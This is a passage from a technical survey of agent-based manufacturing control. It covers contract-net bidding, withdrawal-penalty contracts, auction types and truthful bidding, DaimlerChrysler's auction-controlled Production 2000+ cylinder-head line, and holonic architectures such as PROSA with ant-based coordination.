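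Agents can also award jobs one at a time and trade them afterwards. In *Task Allocation Search*, Vidal describes a protocol in which agents pass on one task at a time whenever this improves the overall result. This is enough in the two-machine factory, where moving job 1 from A to B reduces the makespan from 8 to 5. But Vidal points out that the method often gets stuck. For example, suppose two jobs are on different machines, and each needs 5 minutes on its present machine and 4 on the other. Moving either job alone raises the makespan from 5 to 9, although a swap would reduce it to 4. If agents may make any deal, with any number of jobs and partners, a single deal can always produce the best schedule, but they still have to find it among all the possible deals.

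Agents that trade after the award need a way out of binding contracts. In Smith's protocol, the manager could cancel a contract. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, explain that this was acceptable because the contractors were cooperative and did not mind losing work they had already done. For self-interested agents, they propose contracts that set a penalty for each side in advance, which either side can pay to withdraw at any time.

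In the two-machine factory, suppose that each minute of delay costs a job agent €1, and that job 2 arrives after machine A has contracted to finish job 1 at minute 4. If A breaks the contract and drills job 2 first, job 2 finishes four minutes earlier, so its agent would pay up to €4. Job 1 moves to B and finishes one minute later, which costs its agent €1. With a penalty between €1 and €4, A can therefore pay the penalty out of what job 2's agent offers, nobody is worse off, and the makespan falls from 8 minutes to 5. If the penalty is above €4, A keeps to the contract and the makespan stays at 8. If it is below €1, A still withdraws, but job 1's agent loses money.

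Penalties also reduce the computation needed for bidding, because an agent can bid on a rough estimate, do the full calculation only if it wins, and withdraw if the contract turns out to be bad. However, each side may strategically keep a contract it no longer wants, hoping that the other will withdraw first and pay the penalty. The contract may then survive even though both would be better off without it. Sandholm and Lesser proved that, despite this behaviour, contracts with withdrawal penalties can raise the expected payoff of both sides and allow some deals that fully binding contracts would rule out.

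Their model has two agents and one contract, and each agent's chance of a better outside offer is independent of the other's. This assumption is doubtful in a factory, where one broken machine can reduce every agent's alternatives at once. The size of the penalty also has to be set. *Leveled commitment contracts with myopic and strategic agents* compared a range of settings and found that low penalties above zero worked best in all of them. Lesser (2011) later studied agents that negotiate the penalty together with the contract price.

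### Auctions and prices

The contract net resembles a familiar kind of auction. Bussmann classifies it as a one-sided, first-price, sealed-bid auction, because each bidder makes one offer that the others cannot see and the winner gets the terms it offered. These are the main types, described for a seller who wants a high price:

| Auction | Procedure | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | Buyers openly raise their bids until nobody goes higher | The highest bid |
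| Dutch | The auctioneer lowers the price until a buyer accepts | The accepted price |
| First-price sealed-bid | Each buyer makes one secret bid | The winner's own bid |
| Vickrey | Each buyer makes one secret bid | The second-highest bid |
| Continuous double | Buyers and sellers make offers at any time, and the auctioneer matches them | Depends on the matching rules |

A job agent looking for a machine is buying instead of selling, so the lowest price or the earliest finish wins.

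All of these auctions settle a price, or a price and a quantity, for something already fixed. Bussmann contrasts them with negotiation, in which two agents exchange complete proposals until both accept one or either withdraws. The agents can trade one aspect of a deal for another, so a customer's agent might accept a later delivery in return for a finer finish. Negotiation is more flexible but needs agents that can judge every aspect of a proposal.

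Prices can also supply the information missing from job 1's auction. Machine A's time can be divided into two slots, minutes 0 to 4 and minutes 4 to 8, with a charge only for the first. With delay still costing €1 a minute, job 1's agent will pay at most €1 for the first slot, because B would finish the job only one minute later. Job 2's agent will pay up to €4, because its next best option is A's second slot, which ends four minutes later. At any price between these two amounts, job 1 goes to B and job 2 to A. The agents thus reach the 5-minute schedule, although each considers only the price and its own costs.

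*Auction Protocols for Decentralized Scheduling* (Wellman, Walsh and colleagues, 2001) studies such a market for a factory with eight one-hour slots. Each customer has one job, with a length, a deadline and a value in dollars. Prices are in equilibrium if every agent gets the slots it would choose at those prices and no unsold slot costs more than the factory's minimum. In the paper's example, one equilibrium is $6.25 for each of the first three slots and $3.25 for each of the others.

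An equilibrium allocation always has the highest possible total value. The proof is short if the factory's minimum prices are zero. An agent's surplus is the value of its slots minus what it pays for them. In equilibrium, each agent has the largest surplus it can get at the given prices, so no other allocation has a larger total surplus at those prices. No other allocation brings in larger payments either, because every slot with a price above zero is already sold. Total value is surplus plus payments, so no other allocation can have a higher total value.

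An equilibrium may not exist. Wellman and colleagues give an example with two slots and two agents. One agent needs both slots and values its finished job at $3, while the other needs either slot and values its job at $2. The best allocation gives both slots to the first agent. To keep the second agent out, each slot must cost at least $2, but then the pair costs at least $4 and the first agent will not buy it. An equilibrium always exists when each job needs only one slot, but not always when jobs need several, and most jobs in a job shop need several operations. Wellman and colleagues add markets for combinations of slots, which brings back the problem of joint bidding.

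Buying slots separately is also risky because an agent may win only some of the slots it needs and have to pay for time it cannot use. In *Price Prediction Strategies for Market-Based Scheduling*, MacKie-Mason, Osepayshvili and colleagues (2004) studied agents that reduce this risk by forecasting prices before they bid.

Time is another difficulty. Bussmann describes a standard method in which a central controller raises or lowers prices until supply matches demand, and production can begin only after the prices have settled. After a breakdown, the controller would presumably have to search for prices again. He also questions markets in which machines bid their costs and management awards the work so as to maximise "profit". This profit exists only inside the control system, and he found no clear evidence that increasing it served the company's goals. Similarly, the schedule that maximises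 total value in a market may not have the shortest makespan.

### Does a factory with one owner negotiate?

The definition used by Reinpold and colleagues requires agreement between systems that "may have conflicting interests". In most factories, one company owns all the machines and has commissioned all the agents, so it is not obvious whose interests could conflict.

Shaw and Whinston give the best evidence that the bidding is only distributed computation. They note that if cells bid their processing times and the lowest bid wins, the auction "is precisely" the shortest-processing-time rule, a standard dispatching rule that a central computer could apply. The machine agents evaluate a formula and the manager picks the lowest result. Bussmann, citing the psychologist Dean Pruitt, describes negotiation among people as a process in which the parties state contradictory demands and then move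 towards agreement by conceding or looking for alternatives, none of which happens in a single round of sealed bids.

Bidding can have advantages even without a conflict. Bussmann reports simulations in which Shaw's bidding cells outperformed a central scheduler, even when both used the shortest-processing-time rule. He attributes the difference to the cells using their own current state, while the central scheduler used a copy. A central scheduler with equally current data should have matched them.

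Agents with a common owner can still have conflicting local goals. Both job agents have the goal of going first on A, but only one can. Smith's own example has a similar tension, since a manager's goal is to have sensors spread across its area, while a sensor node's goal is to have the nearest manager. He considered the protocol's ability to express such differences an advantage. His definition of negotiation requires a local process without central control, a two-way flow of information, separate evaluation by each party and agreement by mutual selection, but it does not mention conflict. The contract net meets all four conditions.

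The conflict between jobs over machine A is real, but the owner created it by giving each job its own agent and goal, and can settle it with a formula that weighs one job's delay against the other's. This changes when the agents act for different people. *Decentralized Supply Chain Formation* (Walsh and Wellman, 2011) uses a price system to decide which firms will supply which others. A firm in such a chain may prefer to keep its costs private, and no common owner can order it to accept a loss. Departments within one company can be in a similar position if management judges each by its own results.

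Calling an exchange a negotiation is useful mainly when an agent, or the people behind it, could gain by giving a false bid. Otherwise, "negotiation" adds little to "computation" as a description. The broader definition is legitimate, but a survey that uses it will count every contract net as negotiation, even when no one has anything to bargain over.

### When honest bids matter

Wellman and colleagues observe that agents free to set their own priorities will claim the highest priority for everything unless something discourages them. Machine agents can similarly distort a schedule by making false offers. Suppose B's agent aims to keep its machine busy. After job 1 has gone to A, A honestly offers to finish job 2 in 8 minutes. B's agent offers 7, wins the job, and then takes the full 12.

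An agent programmed to report its true finish time will not bid dishonestly. Designers have to address dishonest bidding when agents learn from experience which bids win, when separate companies supply the agents, or when a department's budget depends on how much work its machines receive.

Payments do not by themselves ensure that a job goes to the machine with the lowest cost. Suppose job 1 costs machine A €4 and machine B €5, and the lowest bid wins. In a first-price auction, the winner is paid what it bid, so A's agent has a reason to bid more than €4. If it bids €5.50 because it expects B to bid €6, but B bids €5, the job goes to B even though A could do it for less.

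In a Vickrey auction, the lowest bidder still wins but receives the second-lowest bid. Machine A would receive €5 whether it bid €4 or €4.90, so overstating its cost gains it nothing and risks losing the job. Bidding below its cost risks a loss. If a rival had bid €3, A could win by bidding €2, but it would receive €3 for work that costs it €4. Each agent's best bid is therefore its true cost, whatever the others bid, so it doesn't need to guess their bids.

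This reasoning applies to a single auction. In a series of auctions, an agent may do better by holding back capacity for a later job, so honest bidding is not always its best strategy. A Vickrey auction also does not prevent short-sighted allocation. If the machines honestly offer 4 and 5 minutes for job 1, A still wins it, and the makespan is still 8.

A generalised version handles several jobs together. Each agent reports its value for every possible allocation, a central program picks the best one, and each agent pays for the loss its presence causes the others. In the two-machine factory, with delay at one euro a minute, job 2's agent would pay €1 because it delays job 1 by a minute. Job 1's agent would pay nothing, because job 2 finishes at minute 4 with or without it. The €1 is also the lowest price at which the market for A's first slot balanced. But the central program has to solve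 the whole scheduling problem, then solve it again without each agent in turn to work out the payments.

Wurman, Walsh and Wellman (1998), in *Flexible double auctions for electronic commerce*, analysed a general family of auctions with many buyers and sellers. Under some conditions, the auction rules could make honest bidding the best strategy for the buyers or for the sellers, but not for both, and only if each bid was for a single unit.

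A company that owns both sides of a negotiation, as DaimlerChrysler did when it ran a production line by auction, can simply compare each machine's bids with the finish times it later records, and correct the program of any agent whose bids are wrong.

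## An auction-controlled production line at DaimlerChrysler

In 1999 DaimlerChrysler installed a production system in Stuttgart that used auctions to assign workpieces to machines. The workpieces were cylinder heads, the castings that close off the top of an engine's cylinders. An industrial consortium led by DaimlerChrysler had developed the system, called Production 2000+. Bussmann, one of the developers, calls it probably the first full-scale industrial production system to run on agents. The consortium published the control mechanism but not the details of its software.

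Car makers usually made such parts on transfer lines, where every workpiece passes through the same row of machines. Suessmann, Colombo and Neubert (2002), in *An Agent-Based Approach Towards the Design of Industrial Holonic Control Systems*, report that single machines on such lines could reach 98% utilisation, while whole factories reached only about 50 to 70%. They blame the single line, where any bottleneck holds up everything else. A rough calculation gives a similar result. If 20 machines in a row each stop 2% of the time, independently and with no buffers between them, all 20 run at once only 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of the time.

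### Machines, conveyors and agents

Production 2000+ used computer-controlled machine tools that could each perform a range of operations, and each operation could be done on at least two machines. If one machine broke down, another could take over its work, but only if workpieces could get past the broken machine and the pallets queuing in front of it.

The engineers therefore built the line from identical modules, each with a machine, three one-way conveyors, two switches and a shifting table that moves pallets sideways. The supply conveyor takes pallets into the machine, the forward conveyor takes them past it, and the backward conveyor returns them to earlier machines. A pallet can travel from any machine to any other. If the supply conveyor at its destination is full, the pallet circles on the forward and backward conveyors until there is space, so the transport system also serves as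 a buffer.

Bussmann and Schild (2000), in *Self-Organizing Manufacturing Control*, call the control mechanism West, from the German *Werkstücksteuerung*, or workpiece control. It has three types of agent:

- A workpiece agent, like the job agents in the two-machine factory, keeps track of which operations its workpiece has had and looks for a machine to do the next.
- A machine agent bids for workpieces and limits how many its machine has to deal with.
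- A switch agent decides which waiting pallet to serve first and where to send it.

The agents for the shifting tables ran on the PLCs that moved the tables, and the others ran on industrial PCs.

The designers could have divided up the transport system differently. Suessmann and colleagues of Schneider Electric, which programmed the agents, tried a design method on a layout that included the cylinder-head system. The method puts all interdependent objects into one agent, and it produced a single huge agent for the whole transport system. They considered such an agent difficult to program and extend, so they proposed several transport agents with a coordinating agent above them.

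### The auction

A workpiece agent holds an auction when its workpiece enters the system and again each time the workpiece leaves a machine. The procedure is a contract net with one round of bidding:

1. The workpiece agent sends its remaining operations, in order, to the machines that may come next.
2. Each machine agent checks whether its machine can perform the first of these operations and has room for another workpiece. If so, it bids. The bid states how many workpieces the machine already has and how many of the remaining operations it could perform in a row, starting with the first.
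3. The workpiece agent chooses the machine with the fewest workpieces. If there is a tie, it chooses the one that can perform more operations. If nobody bids, it calls for bids again.

The number of workpieces in a bid is the size of what Bussmann and Schild call the machine's "virtual buffer". For a machine *M*, it is

*P*(*M*) = *P*in(*M*) + *P*out(*M*).

*P*in is the number of workpieces that have chosen *M* and still need processing there, and *P*out is the number that *M* has finished but that have not yet found another machine. *M* has room only if *P*(*M*) is below a fixed limit, *P*max(*M*), which should not exceed the space on its conveyor section.

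Suppose a workpiece needs drilling, milling and tapping (cutting a screw thread), in that order, and each machine has a limit of four.

| Machine | Still to process | Finished but blocked | Can perform | Bid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 0 | Drilling, milling, tapping | 2 workpieces, 3 operations |
| B | 1 | 0 | Drilling | 1 workpiece, 1 operation |
| C | 0 | 1 | Drilling, milling | 1 workpiece, 2 operations |
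| D | 0 | 0 | Milling, tapping | None, because it cannot drill |
| E | 1 | 3 | Drilling | None, because it is full |

C wins because it has as few workpieces in its buffer as B and can perform more operations. A could do all the work in one stop, but the number of workpieces in the buffer takes priority.

These bids contain no finish times. The number of workpieces is a reasonable guide to the wait when the machines are identical, but it can be a poor one when they differ. A machine with two workpieces that take 10 minutes each will win over a machine with three that take 2 minutes each, although the first would be free after 20 minutes and the second after 6.

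A machine agent bids even while its machine is broken. Bussmann and Schild argue that the auction concerns future work, and that a machine's current condition is a poor guide to its condition when the workpiece arrives. If the repair takes long, the buffer fills up, the agent stops bidding and later workpieces go to other machines. Workpieces that have already chosen the broken machine must wait, because under the published protocol they get no new auction until they leave it, but a low buffer limit keeps their number small.

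Since one company designed all the agents, Bussmann and Schild saw no need for a Vickrey auction or any other protection against dishonest bids.

After the auction, the workpiece agent deals with one switch at a time. The switch agent sends the pallet directly towards its destination if it can. If that exit is occupied, it sends the pallet another way and raises the pallet's priority by one. Switches serve the pallet with the highest priority first, so a pallet that has been diverted several times eventually gets through.

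### How a bottleneck reaches the loading station

Parunak's YAMS, as Bussmann describes it, had already limited work in process by having transport agents hold a pallet back if its destination had too many. The virtual buffer extends this idea by also counting finished workpieces that cannot move on.

The effect is easiest to see in a row of three machines, each with a limit of three workpieces. Every operation takes one minute, and the loading station can add one workpiece a minute. Each machine starts with one workpiece to process, and then machine 3 breaks down. In the table, "1 + 2" means one workpiece still to process and two finished but blocked.

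| Minute | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | New workpiece loaded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 | |
| 1 | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 | 2 + 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 + 0 | 1 + 0 | 3 + 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 + 0 | 1 + 1 | 3 + 0 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 + 0 | 1 + 2 | 3 + 0 | Yes |
| 5 | 1 + 1 | 0 + 3 | 3 + 0 | Yes |
| 6 | 1 + 2 | 0 + 3 | 3 + 0 | Yes |
| 7 | 0 + 3 | 0 + 3 | 3 + 0 | No |

Machine 3 is full after two minutes, machine 2 after four and machine 1 after six. At minute 7 no machine bids for the next workpiece, so the loading station stops, although no agent has sent it a message about the breakdown.

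When machine 3 is running again and finishes a workpiece, its agent can bid for another from machine 2. Machine 2 then has room for a workpiece from machine 1, and machine 1 can accept a new one from the loading station, so one workpiece enters the line for each one that leaves. If machine 3 now needs two minutes per workpiece, the loading station will settle into releasing one every two minutes.

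If the agents counted only unprocessed workpieces, machine 2 would never appear full. It would keep accepting one workpiece a minute, and finished workpieces would pile up on the conveyors.

The limits are meant to stop the inflow before the conveyors fill up. Full conveyors would also stop the loading station, but Bussmann and Schild argue that by then the transport system has jammed, and a jam can reduce output long after the machine that caused it is working again.

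In the real layout, several machines share each operation, so when one fails, its work first goes to the others. The blockage spreads back only if the others cannot keep up, and only to machines whose finished workpieces need the overloaded operation next. Its path therefore depends on the products in the system at the time. Nobody has to specify this path in advance, which Bussmann and Schild consider the unique feature of their mechanism.

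### Two full machines

Some workpieces have to return to an earlier machine, for example to be repaired. The engineers therefore specify which machines a workpiece may go to next from each machine, and which of these moves go forward, in the main direction of production. The forward moves must not form a cycle. All other permitted moves go backward.

The auction described so far invites bids only from machines ahead of the workpiece. If it simply invited bids from machines behind it as well, the line could come to a standstill. Suppose machine 1 comes before machine 2, and each is full, holding three workpieces it has finished. The workpieces at machine 1 all need machine 2 next, and those at machine 2 all have to go back to machine 1. Neither machine's agent bids because its machine is full, so none of the workpieces can ever move.

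To prevent this, the full protocol lets a machine agent bid even when its machine is full, but the bid must contain a warning. Workpiece agents normally ignore such bids. A workpiece agent may accept one only if no machine that lies forward has bid and all the bids it received contain warnings. The chosen machine then has to take the workpiece, even if this exceeds its limit. Bussmann and Schild call this an "enforcement award".

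In the example, the workpieces at machine 1 have a bid from a machine further forward, so they wait. A workpiece at machine 2 has only a backward bid with a warning, so it can force its way into machine 1. Machine 1 now has four workpieces and machine 2 has two, so machine 2 can accept one from machine 1, which brings both back to three.

Bussmann and Schild prove that the mechanism never reaches such a deadlock. In their proof, machine *X* blocks machine *Y* when *Y* has a finished workpiece that could go to *X* if *X* had room. In a deadlock, machines block one another in a cycle. But a machine that lies backward of *Y* can never block it, because *Y*'s workpiece could use an enforcement award. Each machine in the cycle must therefore be waiting for one that lies forward of it, which is impossible because the forward moves contain no cycle.

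The theorem covers only machines waiting for room in each other's virtual buffers. It does not rule out two pallets blocking each other at a switch, or a workpiece getting stuck because every machine that can perform its next operation is broken.

### Total load and fairness

Enforcement awards can push a machine over its limit, so the conveyors might still overfill. However, Bussmann and Schild show that, under one condition, the total number of workpieces in the virtual buffers never exceeds the sum of the machines' limits.

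The condition is that each feedback loop must have a single point of entry, meaning that workpieces from outside can enter it only at its starting machine. A feedback loop goes forward from that machine through one or more others and returns to it by a backward move. A machine that sends a workpiece back to itself also counts as a loop.

The proof tracks the number of workpieces in the loop. An enforcement award leaves this number unchanged because it moves a workpiece from one machine in the loop to the starting machine. The move frees a place at the machine the workpiece came from, but no workpiece from outside the loop can take it. Outside workpieces can enter only at the starting machine, whose agent will not accept them while the machine is full.

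This condition is hard to meet in a plant where several machines share each operation. Suppose machines 1a and 1b perform the first operation, machines 2a and 2b perform the second, and workpieces may go back from the second pair to the first. The loop from 1a to 2a and back has a second entrance, because 1b can also send workpieces to 2a. Suppose also that all four machines are full, with three workpieces each. A workpiece from 2a then enters 1a despite the limit, so 1a holds four. Machine 1b sends a finished workpiece to the free place at 2a and accepts a new one from the loading station. The system now holds 13 workpieces, although the limits add up to 12.

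One extra workpiece may do no harm, since engineers can set the limits below what the conveyors can hold. But the theorem no longer guarantees there will be room. A line that permits no backward moves avoids the problem because it never needs an enforcement award.

The published mechanism also does not guarantee fairness, by which Bussmann and Schild mean that every workpiece gets a machine after a finite number of rounds. If several workpieces are waiting for the same full machine, each repeats its call for bids, and the next free place may not go to the one that has waited longest. A workpiece could therefore wait indefinitely while the line keeps running.

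Bussmann and Schild suggest two remedies. Workpieces could have budgets, and the richest would choose first and then pay a tax to the others that wanted the same machine. This requires a central board that displays all demands and bids. Alternatively, each machine could keep a queue of the workpieces waiting to choose it, which needs no central component. Bussmann and Schild say fairness was an essential part of the installed prototype but leave the details for another publication.

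### Simulation results

The developers simulated the system with real product types and cycle times, and based the pattern of breakdowns on existing machines. A typical configuration had 36 machines in four blocks of 5 to 11 identical machines. In a run that Bussmann and Schild describe as characteristic, covering 63 hours of operation, the system averaged 70.54 workpieces an hour, or 99.7% of the theoretical optimum of 70.73. DaimlerChrysler's existing lines at the time achieved at most 75% of their theoretical throughput.

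One run can show that the mechanism is capable of nearly optimal output under realistic disturbances, but not how much output varies between runs or how low it could fall in a bad week. *Self-Organizing Manufacturing Control* does not report the number of runs or their spread. It also does not explain how the developers calculated the optimum, including whether they deducted the time when machines were broken, which affects how impressive the 99.7% figure is.

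The comparison with existing lines also doesn't show how much the auctions contributed, because Production 2000+ had interchangeable machines and conveyors that could take a pallet anywhere, as well as different control software. Measuring the auctions' effect would have required running another control program on the same layout, and the developers report no such test. Since the machines in each block were identical, a simple rule that sends each workpiece to the shortest queue might have done about as well. West is close to that rule, with a limit on queue length.

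Jennings and Bussmann (2003) argue against a central controller because building and maintaining an up-to-date picture of the whole system would take too long, the controller would slow the system down, and everything would depend on one computer. The last reason is the strongest, because the auction needs little information, mainly one count and a list of possible operations for each machine, and few decisions. If each workpiece in the simulation visited one machine in every block, the system had to make about 280 choices an hour, or one every 13 seconds, which is not a heavy load for a computer.

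The developers also simulated a less orderly factory, which made different products one at a time, with operations spread irregularly over the machines. This resembles the flexible job shop, where choosing machines well is much harder than when the machines are identical. Bussmann and Schild call the performance "still satisfactory" but give no figure, because the process was too complex for them to calculate the optimum. An upper limit on output, based on the total work each machine could do, would have allowed a rough comparison. Their near-optimal result therefore applies only to the regular case.

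### Five years in the plant

DaimlerChrysler installed the six-machine prototype in the engine plant at Stuttgart-Untertürkheim. It was a bypass to an existing high-volume line for cylinder heads, so the plant did not have to rely on an untried control system for all its output.

In performance tests, the prototype achieved nearly the throughput that the simulations had predicted, though the developers published no figures. This agreement suggests that the simulations had not left out anything important, such as delays in transport or communication. It does not directly confirm the result for 36 machines, since the plant had only six.

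The company then moved the prototype to another location and added two machining units and an automatic loading machine. According to Bussmann, the expanded line made cylinder heads for the four-cylinder diesel engine in the Mercedes-Benz C- and E-Class 220 CDI. In 2003, Jennings and Bussmann reported more than two years of routine operation. The system ran for five years in all, until the company stopped making that type of cylinder head.

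These years of series production are better evidence of reliability than any simulation, because they exposed the control system to faults that nobody thought to model. They are weaker evidence of productivity. Leitão and Vrba (2011), in *Recent Developments and Future Trends of Industrial Agents*, credit the system with a 20% increase in productivity but do not give a baseline. The figure does not match the simulation results either, since going from 75% to 99.7% of the optimum would be an increase of about a third.

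### Why DaimlerChrysler did not build a second one

Despite the successful trial, DaimlerChrysler never installed another Production 2000+ system. The developers said this was because a technical advantage does not necessarily bring an economic one, or at least not one that a company can measure.

The system's main advantage over other modern lines was that it could process almost any kind of product, so a change of product did not require a new line. But the company had to pay for the flexible machines and conveyors at the start and would benefit only if its products changed. If, for example, the flexible system cost an extra €2 million and a change of product would cost €5 million more on a conventional line, the investment would pay off on average only when the chance of such a change was above 40%. The chance would need to be higher still to make up for the saving coming years after the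 expense.

The amounts in this example are invented, and the real ones would have been hard to estimate. From their experience with agent-based control in the car industry, Suessmann and colleagues say a company could cut its time to market by around 10%. They do not describe how they measured this or what it was worth in money.

DaimlerChrysler also had a cheaper alternative, the gantry loading system, in which a handling device travels on an overhead rail and moves workpieces in and out of the machines below. Gantry systems have very limited flexibility, but they achieved comparable productivity gains without the expensive conveyors and switches of Production 2000+. Their limited flexibility was usually enough, because a single line rarely made more than two or three major product variants at the same time. Nearly all the production systems that DaimlerChrysler installed in the years after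 the project were gantry systems.

The success of gantry loading also suggests that much of the improvement over transfer lines did not depend on agents. A line can keep working when a machine breaks down if it has other machines for the same operation and a way to get parts to them. The auctions made good use of a very flexible layout, but most of the company's lines did not need that much flexibility.

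The calculation could give a different result in an industry whose products change more often or vary more. The developers acknowledged that their assessment leaned heavily towards car making. They advised researchers to consider from the start of a project what business advantage a new technology would bring.

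## Coordination and cooperation

Agents can coordinate their actions without negotiating. On DaimlerChrysler's line, agents used auctions to assign workpieces to machines, but the switch agents followed a fixed priority rule to decide which pallet to serve first.

Coordination means aligning the actions of several agents towards a common objective. Cooperation means achieving together what none of the agents could achieve alone. Negotiation is one means to either. A factory that makes heavy pump housings could contain all of these cases:

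- Coordination alone: two driverless vehicles meet in an aisle, and each keeps to the right. They exchange no messages and neither helps with the other's load. Bussmann calls such a convention a social law.
- Cooperation without negotiation: two robots lift a housing that is too heavy for either, following a program that an engineer wrote. They still have to coordinate, because both must lift at the same moment.
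- Negotiation alone: two order agents exchange offers over the same hour in a furnace and break off without a deal.

Cooperation without any coordination is hard to find. The nearest case is two drilling machines sharing a batch of 100 plates that one machine could not finish by the noon deadline. Each machine can drill its 50 plates independently of the other, but someone must first coordinate the work by dividing the batch.

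Bussmann quotes the organisation researchers Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston, who define coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". Two jobs that need the same drill depend on each other through a shared resource. If a mill needs the part that the drill is working on, the part has to arrive at the right time and place and in the right condition. A housing and its lid, made on different machines, have to fit together. Dependencies can also be beneficial. *Design of Holonic Manufacturing Systems* (Van Brussel and Valckenaers, 2017) describes a heat-treatment plant where a full furnace costs almost the same to run as a partly loaded one, so processing orders that need similar temperatures together saves money.

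Agents can discover such dependencies by exchanging outlines of their plans. In partial global planning, a method that Bussmann reviews, agents use these outlines to identify common goals, drop duplicate work and do a task earlier if that helps another agent. A social law avoids the messages and computation this requires, but somebody has to find a suitable law first, and a law about using aisles doesn't help agents choose a drill.

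### Hierarchy, heterarchy and holons

Factories also differ in who has the authority to settle a dependency.

| Organisation | Who decides | What information travels | What tends to fail first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchy | Each level, within limits set by the level above | Timetables or goals go down, progress reports go up | The timetable, once events depart from it |
| Heterarchy | Each controller, for its own machine | Requests and offers between equals | Overall performance, because nobody sees the whole factory |
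| Holonic mixture | Each unit, with advice from above | Advice goes down, refusals go up, agreements go sideways | The balance, if units follow outdated advice or abandon good advice too readily |

Supporters of heterarchy wanted to get rid of stale central data and of control programs that must cover an enormous number of cases. Bussmann points out that autonomy alone doesn't achieve this. If every controller pursues only its own goals, production becomes chaotic, so the controllers also have to cooperate on the factory's goals.

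The holonic approach takes its name from "holon", a word the writer Arthur Koestler coined from the Greek *holos*, "whole", and the ending of words like "proton". He observed that the units of living things and societies are usually both wholes and parts. He drew on Herbert Simon's parable about two watchmakers who are often interrupted. Suppose a watch has 1,000 parts, each part carries a 1% chance of an interruption, and an unfinished assembly falls apart when its maker puts it down. A watchmaker who assembles the watch in one go finishes about one attempt in 23,000, while one who builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts finishes about 90% of them at the first attempt.

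Holonic manufacturing applies this idea to factories, using holons that can handle problems themselves but also accept guidance. Van Brussel and Valckenaers call this structure a "loose" hierarchy. A holon can belong to several hierarchies or form a temporary one. It does not depend on other holons working correctly, and the level above advises it instead of commanding it. An international research programme, planned to last ten years, adopted the approach in 1994. By the time Bussmann wrote, the programme had more than 30 partners in industry and universities.

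### One order through PROSA

PROSA, developed at the University of Leuven, is probably the clearest account of which holons a factory needs. *Reference architecture for holonic manufacturing systems* (Van Brussel, Wyns et al., 1998) defines three basic types, for products, resources and orders, and an optional staff type. The name stands for product-resource-order-staff architecture.

Suppose a customer orders a steel bracket that needs a hole and then a slot. The factory has two drilling machines, A and B, and two milling machines, C and D. Its conveyors run from A only to C and from B only to D. A product holon stores how to make this type of bracket, an order holon looks after this particular bracket, and each machine has a resource holon. They handle the order as follows:

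1. The order holon reports the state of the bracket to the product holon, which finds out what the machines can do and returns the possible next operations. Here they are drilling on A and drilling on B.
2. The order holon asks the resource holons what would happen if the bracket arrived at a certain time. Each resource holon works out the likely finish time and quality from its own agenda. Van Brussel and Valckenaers call this virtual execution.
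3. The order holon does the same for milling, compares the complete routes, chooses one and reserves time on its machines.
4. Just before drilling begins, the product holon sends the process parameters, such as the cutting speed, to the resource holon, which starts the machine, monitors it and reports the result.
5. The order holon records that the bracket now has its hole and asks the product holon about the next operation.

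This division keeps changes local. A new cutting speed affects only the product holon, and adding a third drilling machine means adding a resource holon for it.

A staff holon adds expert advice, for example from a central scheduling program. The order holon follows the advice unless it becomes infeasible or the order holon finds a significantly better solution. The makespan can depend on how large a gain counts as significant. In the two-machine factory, a staff holon could calculate the best schedule, which takes 5 minutes, and advise job 1 to use machine B. But job 1 would take 4 minutes on A instead of 5 on B, a gain of 20%. If the order holon departs from advice for a gain of 10% or more, it chooses A and the makespan rises to 8 minutes. If it needs a gain of at least 30%, it follows the advice and the factory keeps the 5-minute schedule.

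Leitão and colleagues list two industrial systems based on PROSA, one for part of a Daimler-Benz painting centre in Sindelfingen and one for a semiconductor wafer plant. Van Brussel and Valckenaers compare the first implementations to cars on a road. The weakness of these implementations was that each order holon steered its workpiece from station to station without coordinating with the others or looking far ahead.

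### Scouts, bookings and evaporation

The Leuven group based its remedy on how ants look for food. An ant that finds food lays a trail of pheromone, a scented substance, on its way home. Other ants follow the trail and reinforce it. When the food runs out, they stop reinforcing the trail and it evaporates. An ant senses only the ground in front of it, but it can get information from the trail about a place it has never visited.

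Valckenaers, Hadeli and colleagues (2002) class the contract net among the schemes in which agents deal with each other explicitly. Agents that use traces do not need to do this, because they only have to read what others have left behind. Holvoet and Valckenaers (2007) implement this idea in software in *Exploiting the Environment for Coordinating Agent Intentions*. Their environment is a map of the factory with a place for notes at every machine and conveyor. Small, short-lived programs called ants travel through it.

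*Feasibility ants* travel upstream from the machines, against the flow of work. An ant from milling machine D records at B that a workpiece drilled there can go on to milling. The ant copies itself wherever several routes lead upstream, so designers have to limit the number of copies or the distance ants travel to avoid flooding the network.

*Exploration ants* are agents that an order agent sends along possible routes. Each ant queries every machine on its route about the effect of the workpiece arriving at a given minute, and returns with an estimate for the whole route. Suppose the bracket needs 4 minutes of drilling on A or 5 on B, then 6 minutes of milling, on C if it was drilled on A and on D if it was drilled on B. C has no free time before minute 20, while D is free. The route through A ends at minute 26 and the route through B at minute 11. An auction for the drilling alone would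 have chosen A because it drills faster.

*Intention ants* then follow the chosen route and book time on its machines. These bookings also evaporate, so the order agent has to keep sending ants to renew them. If D breaks down, the next intention ant reports a later finish. The order agent can then switch to another route, and its old bookings disappear without a cancellation message. The machines can also use their bookings to forecast their workload and give later scouts better information.

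Holvoet and Valckenaers argue that contract-net systems lack such forecasts and therefore work best in uniform factories. They say that the approach of Bussmann and his co-authors, for example, can control a set of similar machines with flexible transport, but cannot control a mix of fast single-purpose machines and slow versatile ones, or a plant where some routes do not exist.

Even with the forecasts, an order agent chooses what is best for its own order. In the two-machine factory, job 1's agent would still book A, producing the same 8-minute schedule as the one-at-a-time auctions.

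Van Brussel and Valckenaers used two robotic wheelchairs that had to pass through a narrow corridor in opposite directions to demonstrate the value of bookings. Without coordination, both entered at almost the same time and got in each other's way. When the corridor had its own resource holon, which gave each wheelchair a time slot, one waited outside until the other had come through.

Holvoet and Valckenaers also simulated a real factory that makes parts for weaving machines. A single tram connects its workstations to an automated warehouse, and at busy times the workstations stand idle waiting for it. The factory sent every part back to the warehouse between operations because nobody could reliably predict whether the next machine would be free. The researchers ran their ant-based control with this rule and then made the warehouse visit optional. Tram journeys fell by 30% and total waiting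 time by about 5%. Waiting fell by 24% and 11% at the two bottleneck machines, and their utilisation rose from 91% to 93% and from 89% to 90%.

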